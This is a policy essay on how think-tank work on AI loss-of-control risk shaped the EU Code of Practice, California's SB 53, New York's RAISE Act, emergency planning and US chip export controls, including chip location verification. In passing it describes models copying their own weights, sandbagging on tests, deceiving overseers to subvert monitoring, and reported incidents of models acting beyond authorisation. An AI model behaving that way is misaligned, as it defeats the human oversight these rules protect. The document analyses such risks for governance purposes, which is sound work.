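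The glossary is stronger evidence of RAND's influence. It describes the outside attackers that a developer must at least consider as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, major existing cyberattack infrastructure and no prior access to the target. RAND had described the attackers at its third level in almost the same words, but with a budget in dollars. Two drafters might independently choose a round number like 10^26, but they would be very unlikely to choose the same team, timescale, budget and starting position.

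RAND's security levels rank human attackers. The European Commission's Code also counts AI models as possible insider threats, and tells developers to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Think tanks had promoted weight security mainly as a defence against thieves, but it turned out to be useful against misalignment too. A misaligned model could still do harm through the work its developer gives it.

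### If-then commitments

Security levels don't specify when a company should move from one to the next. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, addressed this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in September 2024. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific protections in place if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready.

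If-then commitments are useful to policymakers because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a biological weapon loses little by agreeing to precautions that apply only if it does. An if-then commitment also keeps the structure of a conceptual risk report better than most proposals do. Like Carlsmith's argument, it is a chain of conditions, but with a test result in place of a premise.

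Companies had started making such promises before Karnofsky's paper. *ANCHOR* traces the practice to two documents from 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Carnegie contributed by explaining the idea to a foreign-policy audience.

The commitment works best for misuse, where developers have at least some idea of what the protections should be, such as refusing certain requests, monitoring accounts and guarding the weights. The protections are much harder to specify for a model that might deceive its overseers. Somani and colleagues at RAND concluded that containing a loss-of-control event would require advances in technical AI safety, and that ordinary cybersecurity might not be enough. If nobody knows how to build adequate protections, a promise to have them ready means little unless the developer is prepared to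 wait until they exist.

The European Code turns the if-then commitment into a procedure. For each serious risk, a developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached, and describe the protections each tier would need. It must estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It must also add a safety margin, partly because tests may miss some of what a model can do. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again.

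Ability still dominates in the European Commission's Code, which requires developers to define the tiers by a model's capabilities but makes it optional to "additionally incorporate" its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. A developer could therefore write tiers for loss of control without mentioning the model's aims.

### The wording in Europe, California and New York

Three official texts now deal with loss of control at the most advanced AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are laws. The European Code is voluntary, but the parts of the AI Act it explains are binding.

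| | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says about loss of control | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evades the control of its developer or user | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Main duties | Assess this risk for every covered model, normally with outside evaluators, and report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of risk assessments | Publish safety protocols and transparency reports |
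| What happens if the risk is too high | The developer may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable | The developer must follow its own framework | Closely follows SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The European text is the closest to Carlsmith's argument. It lists power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes of lost control, and misalignment with human intent as a separate source of risk. Its definition of deception includes a model deliberately underperforming when it notices a test, and it requires developers to design evaluations that make this less likely. Developers must also give outside evaluators access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and to any available record of its reasoning.

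The title page of the Code's safety chapter lists Yoshua Bengio as a chair and GovAI's Markus Anderljung as a vice-chair of its working groups. Both worked on the 2023 paper about evaluations. According to a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting. This evidence of think-tank involvement is much stronger than any available for RAND's role in section 4 of Biden's order, although it doesn't show who wrote which sentence.

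In California the connection is less direct. The legislature's findings in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, cite the governor's report on frontier AI and name loss of control alongside hacking and biological attacks. Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, was one of the report's three leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a passage from the report saying that the evidence behind concerns about loss of control had grown. A think tank's president therefore helped put the subject before legislators, but this doesn't show that Karnofsky's paper influenced the bill, since SB 53's findings credit the AI companies with having already made safety frameworks an industry practice.

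SB 53 counts evading control as a "catastrophic risk" only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In Carlsmith's fourth premise, the damage exceeds $1 trillion, so the law applies to much smaller disasters than the one he described. The law fits his fifth premise less well, because AI systems that gained power gradually, through thousands of small decisions, might never cause a single incident large enough to qualify.

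The law also lists "critical safety incidents" that companies must report. Most of the categories cover only incidents that have already harmed someone. A loss of control, which the law never defines, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if it amounts to a catastrophe under the first definition. Under the fourth category, a developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, as long as this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

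This duty concerns what a model has done to its own developer, whereas the clause in Biden's order concerned how well a model performed a task. It excludes deception that emerges in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is partly reasonable, because researchers who set out to provoke bad behaviour shouldn't have to file an emergency report each time they succeed. But the most careful companies may find their best evidence in evaluations that don't trigger the duty. Some of this evidence may still reach the public, because large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

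SB 53 also covers catastrophic risks from developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, by default every three months. Their published frameworks must cover the possibility that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested evaluating models before developers use them internally, because a model that writes code for AI researchers could do damage before customers have access to it.

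Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects, largely correctly, that SB 53 doesn't require developers to reduce the risks they find. A developer must describe how it applies protections and then do what it described, but it chooses both the danger thresholds and the protections. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that published an impressive framework and ignored it would break the law, though it could comply much more easily if its framework were modest. The European Code goes further by requiring developers to justify their decision to proceed, although they still set their own risk tiers.

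New York's RAISE Act took much of its language from California's law. The list of incidents in IRMI's summary of the act repeats California's clause about deceptive techniques word for word. The main difference is how quickly companies must report incidents. They have 72 hours to notify a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that period can start when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens can't sue under it. The amendments of March 2026 reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Both amounts are small for companies with revenue above $500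 million.

New York's act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 already provides for civil penalties, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary of them isn't due until 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. Outsiders therefore have little official information for judging whether the duties work. The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

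### Planning for an emergency

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, objects to all three reporting systems because a report to a regulator doesn't stop a model that is already out of control. It also notes that the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

RAND Europe's loss-of-control report tries to fill this gap by borrowing the emergency-management stages of detection, escalation and containment. Somani and colleagues found that governments had no common framework for recognising loss of control and that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They recommended a shared definition, regular exercises, protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that developers could use quickly. They also asked governments to consider mandatory incident reporting. The European Code had included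 such reporting about three weeks before RAND published the report on 30 July 2025, so the report can't have been the source of the European rule.

Emergency planning suits officials because they can think a plan would be useful without agreeing with Carlsmith's estimate, or any other, and without deciding whether a system seeks power or has merely malfunctioned. They still need a way to judge how serious a situation is, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels, starting at zero. At level 1, the warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point the same way. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute gave level 2 to a group of incidents in which frontier models had broken through their boundaries and acted against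 real systems without anyone's specific authorisation.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience focused on legal powers. In September 2025 it published 34 proposals for the British government's long-delayed AI bill, timed for the governing Labour Party's annual conference. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises the main ones. Ministers should be able to obtain information from AI companies during a crisis, direct what the companies do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. The centre also wanted a national AI security strategy modelled on Britain's existing one for biological threats. The proposals contain most of what a policy memo needs, since they name a bill, a set of powers and the people who would use them.

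British politicians have since taken up similar ideas. Members of Parliament proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. The similarity doesn't prove that the MPs or the ministers got the idea from the centre.

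Such a power would also have limits that British law can't remove. Closing a data centre in Britain wouldn't stop copies of a model from running abroad, and governments can't easily monitor models whose weights anyone can download. Somani and colleagues warned that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices.

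## From AI risk to controls on chips

Britain would need a new act of Parliament for emergency powers over AI companies, but American officials already had a strong power over AI hardware. Export law lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, forbid companies to ship a listed product to a given country without a licence. Semiconductors were on the list long before large language models existed. Saif Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (CSET, 2020) described the existing controls, including the department's own list and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on exporting goods with military uses.

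Officials could therefore hold back a chip in the way Alstott wanted them to be able to hold back an AI model. They needed no new legislation to do it, so a think tank that could turn a worry about advanced AI into a case for chip controls didn't have to wait for Congress. BIS can also put a rule into force without the months of public comment that most agencies must allow, and it can control foreign goods made with American technology, such as the Nvidia chips that TSMC manufactures in Taiwan.

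### CSET's plan

Very few companies make the machines that produce advanced chips. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or less. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the equipment needed for this. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) predicted that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands withheld their chipmaking machines, Chinese companies would have almost no chance of building advanced chip factories, or of keeping them running, any time soon.

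In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, CSET's researchers advised controlling chipmaking equipment before AI chips, which were "not yet a promising target". A country that can't buy foreign chips will invest in making its own, so exporters should first make sure it can't buy the tools to do so. The researchers thought new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets were unnecessary.

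In January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* turned the analysis into a proposal that the United States and its allies control advanced chipmaking tools "with presumptive denial of licenses", meaning that officials would normally refuse export licenses. The brief singles out two kinds of lithography machine, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and the older argon fluoride immersion. In the full version, Khan (2021) describes the security benefits of China's dependence on foreign chips as one of the policy's aims. As long as China has to import its best chips, the exporting countries keep some leverage over how it uses them.

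### The rules of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. CSIS (2025) also traces the later updates.

| What CSET recommended | What the rules did | How they compare |
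|---|---|---|
| Normally refuse licences for advanced chipmaking tools | Required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and presumed refusal if the factory was Chinese-owned | Very close |
| Concentrate on lithography machines | Added controls on some American tools, such as machines that deposit thin films on silicon | The most important lithography machines come from Dutch and Japanese companies, and the rules mostly didn't reach them |
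| Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | The United States acted alone. Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023 | The allies came later |
| Control tools before AI chips | Restricted AI chips on the same day as the tools | The rules moved faster |
| Leave general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most data alone | Covered some software and technical information tied to the controlled hardware, but not AI models in general | Much the same |

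The rules also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers and stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence.

To define an AI chip, BIS multiplied the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. But the rule applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed this connection, kept the processor's speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

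According to CSIS, BIS later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023, BIS extended the controls to many more of them. The original chip threshold, unlike one for training compute, was easy to stay under because it depended on a feature that mattered less than BIS had assumed.

Khan and Flynn's prediction has not been fairly tested, because the three countries never completely stopped selling chipmaking equipment to China. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced an advanced phone chip for Huawei, apparently using immersion machines of the kind CSET had wanted to withhold. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the leading lithography machines, still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

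### How much credit CSET deserves

CSET published its recommendations before the government acted, and several of its people had joined the government by then. Khan moved to the National Security Council and later advised the Commerce Secretary. Matheny coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House until he left for RAND in mid-2022, a few months before the rules came out.

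Ben Buchanan had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. His 2020 CSET paper, *The AI Triad*, described modern AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power. That description makes chips an obvious place for a government to intervene, as Sastry and colleagues later argued. Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and became its special adviser on AI. His ideas and his job make him a plausible supporter of the controls, but they don't show that he proposed or drafted any part of them.

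Other people had similar ideas, and some had acted on them. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. In December 2020 the administration restricted exports to SMIC, with a presumption of refusal for items needed only for the most advanced chips. This came after Khan's first papers but a month before CSET recommended a presumption of refusal for all of China. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended the same licensing policy as CSET for the same two kinds of lithography machine. Matheny was one of its commissioners, so CSET's ideas may have reached officials through its report, but the report may instead show that those ideas were already common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, also wanted deeper controls on manufacturing equipment,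 agreed with allies.

BIS justified its 2022 controls by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Those concerns gave officials a reason to restrict chips whether or not they had read CSET's reports. CSET's most plausible contribution is its detailed account of which machines mattered and who sold them. Its most distinctive published advice was about sequence, and the government did not follow it.

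### Finding smuggled chips

Export controls work only if somebody can tell where the chips go. In 2023 Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird at IAPS analysed how smugglers might get AI chips into China. In a June 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade can see so little of it.

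Evidence of chip smuggling is now strong. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with his company's chips into China. Neither the indictment nor the testimony establishes how many chips are involved.

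Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a technical remedy for IAPS in 2024, which relies on the time a signal takes to travel. The basic check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip has answered.
3. The server measures the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can be no further away than 200,000 × time ÷ 2.

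If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back. A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area where the chip could be.

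A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because the chip could be in China or in Singapore behind a congested network. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

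A smuggler could also disconnect the chips from the internet. Officials would then have to treat any chip that doesn't respond as suspicious, which would cause problems for honest customers who keep sensitive computers offline. If somebody extracted a chip's secret key, a computer in an approved building could respond in place of the chip while the chip itself was in China. And the check doesn't identify the user, so a Chinese company could rent a chip that had never left Malaysia.

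The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the method is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later behaviour supports his account. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors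 more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays.

### The Chip Security Act and its companions

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required sellers to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted.

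Signal timing remained in the bill as one option among several. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows a check through "a trusted, landmark server". It also lets a company headquartered in the United States certify that it keeps secure and continuous control of its chips. By November 2026 the options included building inspections, company statements and signal timing, which Newsroom America calls the toughest of the three. A regulator who accepted a company's statement would have much weaker evidence than IAPS had proposed. Network engineers had long used the word "landmark" for servers of this kind, so its use in the bill does not prove that IAPS influenced the text.

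The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill together with two others. Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes what they would do:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
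- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment, after giving those countries 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the part on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need permission instead of facing a ban.

The MATCH Act is the closest of the three to what Khan recommended in 2019, and it would cover the lithography machines that the 2022 rules mostly left out.

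Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the package on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress still had to vote on the final defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 per cent. The article attributes the measures' revival to the scandal over Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy. That scandal seems to have done more than any memo to bring the vote closer, but IAPS and CNAS had made the case for location checks well before it, so their work was available when legislators wanted something to pass.

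BIS acted first on rented chips, with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. Biden's order had only asked for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers. A sales executive with customers in Malaysia complained to Martin that the new licences put honest buyers through another layer of checks and risked "vilifying an entire region".

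### Is this a translation of AI risk at all?

Some of the people involved came from the field concerned with catastrophic AI risk. Carrick Flynn had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before CSET, and Open Philanthropy was CSET's main early funder. But their concerns are hard to find in the documents. The title of Khan's 2019 paper refers to competitive advantage. Khan comes closest to a concern with AI itself in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), where he hopes the United States will use its leverage to promote "beneficial use" of the technology. By October 2022, BIS was writing about weapons and surveillance.

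The reasons offered for location checks have moved even further from AI risk. The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, and its political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, supports the Chip Security Act on the ground that it "Makes America More Competitive". The group argues that without location checks, BIS must either restrict exports so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. With checks, it says, American companies could sell more. People who fear that the world is building powerful AI too quickly might not see more chip sales as an advantage. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the same bill, and its title presents the race as a contest to be won.

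The BIS (2026) release announcing the November rule refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", a term that risk researchers reserve for AI far beyond human ability. The danger it describes is that China might rent hardware it isn't allowed to buy, and it doesn't mention losing control of AI.

Chip controls could still reduce the risk Carlsmith described, whatever officials wrote. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead, unlike one only weeks ahead, can slow down to make its systems safe. Chip controls might provide that lead, and they also limit how many developers can train the largest models. But the argument only works if the leading companies use the time for safety, and the export rules let an American company buy as many chips as it can afford without testing anything. The controls also may not reduce the world's total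 computing power. CNAS (2026) argues that while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. If so, blocking an export moves the chip to a different developer, who may train an equally dangerous model with it.

Critics think the controls make the race worse. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that they have accelerated China's effort to build its own chip industry, though it objects mainly to the cost for American companies, not to any effect on safety (ITIF 2025). CSET had warned of this response if chip controls came before controls on chipmaking tools. If the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold it down, it also has less reason to slow its developers. A laboratory short of chips may cut safety tests before it cuts training. It is difficult to measure how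 much of China's effort is a response to the controls, because China was already investing tens of billions of dollars in chip factories in 2020 (Khan and Flynn 2020).

The view that the controls were always about military rivalry fits the text of the rules best. The rules apply by country, regardless of how carefully a developer works, so a reckless laboratory in California can buy chips that a cautious one in Beijing can't. Rules that began as an answer to misalignment would probably include some condition about testing or safeguards. People worried about AI risk had good reasons to support chip controls and supplied some of the research behind them, but the policy was mainly a response to military rivalry.

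### What this does to cooperation with China

The reason given for chip controls matters if someone later proposes an agreement with China. If the controls exist because careless AI development is dangerous, China could in principle get them eased by accepting safety tests and inspections. If they exist to keep China behind, it has nothing to offer, since a safer Chinese AI industry would still be a rival. Officials who have given both reasons can't easily say what would end the controls.

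In practice, Trump has treated access to the chips as something to trade. He said he discussed China's purchases of American chips with Xi Jinping in October 2025. That December he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The payment to the US Treasury doesn't reduce the risk from an army or a careless laboratory using the chips. When Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over the same controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Beijing had already denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

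Rival countries can still reach some agreements. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement involved no inspections, but a treaty limiting the training of dangerous models would need them. Location checks on chips are among the few ways each country could confirm what the other's data centres contain. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* quotes the House committee on China as supporting such checks to protect "America's AI dominance". Chinese officials who have read that are unlikely to welcome the same technology in their own data centres.

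## Advising officials who face deep uncertainty

When American officials restricted chip exports in 2022, nobody could tell them how soon China might build a dangerous AI system, or whether it ever would. Officials who deal with advanced AI are often in this position. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND's Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes called this deep uncertainty, a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. People who work on AI disagree about all three.

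Advisers can give officials a best estimate despite deep uncertainty, but much of that uncertainty tends to get lost before anyone acts on the estimate. Several recent RAND papers on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) therefore look for advice that doesn't depend on such an estimate.

### How doubt gets lost

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The next person can't check the reasoning, so they have to decide how far to trust the sender. They may then draw a further conclusion and pass on only that. After a few such steps, a guess can look like a fact without anyone having lied.

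Governments can't work without summaries, because ministers can't read every study that bears on their decisions. But this gives power to whoever writes the summaries. March and Simon thought that organisations communicate most easily what their existing vocabulary can describe. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had many terms for pathogens and stolen passwords, but few for an AI system with the wrong aims.

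Advice to officials can understate uncertainty whether it warns or reassures them. Alstott's testimony made the danger from biological weapons look more certain than it was, and RAND's announcement of its red-team study did the same for a reassuring result.

### Carlsmith's arithmetic

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how much a summary can leave out. He gave each of six premises a probability and multiplied them to get his total.

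| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
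| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result depends heavily on premises about which reasonable people disagree. A reader might accept four of his numbers but think that safe systems are harder to build than he does, and that people are less likely to stop a system that has started to seek power. If this reader raises both of those premises from 40 to 70 per cent, the total rises to about 16 per cent. A more optimistic reader who puts both at 20 per cent gets 1.3 per cent, about a twelfth as much, and neither reader has made an obvious mistake.

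Officials often ask whether the technology is really coming. In Carlsmith's calculation, the answer affects the total risk less than they might expect. If the first two premises both rose to 95 per cent, so that somebody would almost certainly build such systems, the total risk would still be only about 9 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make the systems safe and whether people could stop unsafe ones.

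Carlsmith raised his overall estimate in May 2022, in a note added to his abstract, but gave no new numbers for the separate premises. Raising the third and fifth premises from 40 to 56 per cent each would bring the overall estimate to 10 per cent, but so would many other changes. An official given only the two overall estimates would know that Carlsmith had become more worried, but not why.

A memo might reduce all this to one sentence: "Advanced AI systems could escape human control, with catastrophic results." But "could" fits a probability of 1.3, 16 or 90 per cent. A 2015 directive gives American intelligence agencies stricter terms, each tied to a numerical range. On that scale the optimist's 1.3 per cent is "remote", while Carlsmith's original estimate, his revised one (if it was not far above 10 per cent) and the pessimist's 16 per cent are all "very unlikely". An official who reads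 "very unlikely" may put the memo aside, even though regulators would ground an airliner that had a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

It would be more useful to tell officials which premises the overall estimate mostly depends on than to repeat all six numbers, which few officials have time to examine. They would then know that research on making AI systems safe could change the estimate far more than another forecast of when the systems will arrive.

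### How policymakers read uncertain findings

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville tested whether officials would use information about uncertainty if they had it. They asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank events what effect they expected a development programme to have, showed them research findings, and asked again. They could then compare each person's change of mind with the change implied by probability theory.

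The theory recommends an average of the old belief and the new result, in which each counts for more the more precise it is:

new estimate = (old belief ÷ its variance + study result ÷ its variance) ÷ (1 ÷ variance of old belief + 1 ÷ variance of study result)

An official might expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A study then reports a gain of 6 points. If the study's standard error is 1 point, the official should now expect a gain of 5.2 points. If the standard error is 4 points, the official should expect only 2.8. The reported gain is the same in both cases, but the less precise study should change the official's estimate only a little.

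Vivalt and Coville found that people paid too little attention to this difference, a bias they call variance neglect. Their participants also showed "asymmetric optimism", changing their minds more after unexpectedly good results than after unexpectedly bad ones.

These experiments dealt with programmes that governments had already tried and researchers had measured. Nobody can calculate a standard error for Carlsmith's third premise, so officials may treat estimates about AI differently. But if people neglect a margin of error printed beside a result, a think tank can't assume that publishing a range conveys its doubts.

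### Strategies without a forecast

RAND started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* acknowledges that AGI's timelines, technical route and implications are uncertain. The papers that followed use several methods to reach recommendations despite this uncertainty.

One way to advise officials who face deep uncertainty is to compare very different strategies and look for steps that make sense under many of them. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveys existing AI strategies, sets out six archetypes and ends with several "no-regret" steps, which officials would be glad to have taken whichever future arrived. Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to change the balance of power between countries, but think this may take longer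 than some enthusiasts claim.

In September 2026 RAND applied a similar method to superintelligence in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. The paper sets out seven strategies. Under three of them, the United States would live with advanced AI by dominating its development, developing it with a consortium that includes China, or preparing society through measures such as voluntary commitments and incident reporting. Three others are based on the view that the technology is too dangerous. The United States could seek a verified global halt, or stop its own most advanced work and destroy foreign programmes if necessary. If everything else failed, it could build hardened settlements where some people might survive. The seventh strategy is to accelerate and rely on markets and rapid improvement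 to make AI safe.

The choice among them depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building and deploying it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, suppress it or find other ways to protect civilisation |
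| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might act alone | No country can dictate terms |
| Can controls suppress a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | A rival can press ahead while others hold back |

RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy that keeps as many of these choices open as possible. The government would invest in AI safety, in tools for tracking who has computing power and how they use it, and in technology for verifying agreements. It would also overhaul its security institutions and write emergency plans. A global halt and joint development with China would both need verification, so officials can fund verification research without deciding which they want.

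Some of the investments are less neutral, because security agencies that have reorganised themselves around AI will have reasons to oppose a halt. RAND's stated purpose is also both to pursue American advantage and to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". The second aim is much closer to Carlsmith's worry about disempowerment than RAND's 2025 study of extinction was. But a government racing for advantage may have to put survival at risk.

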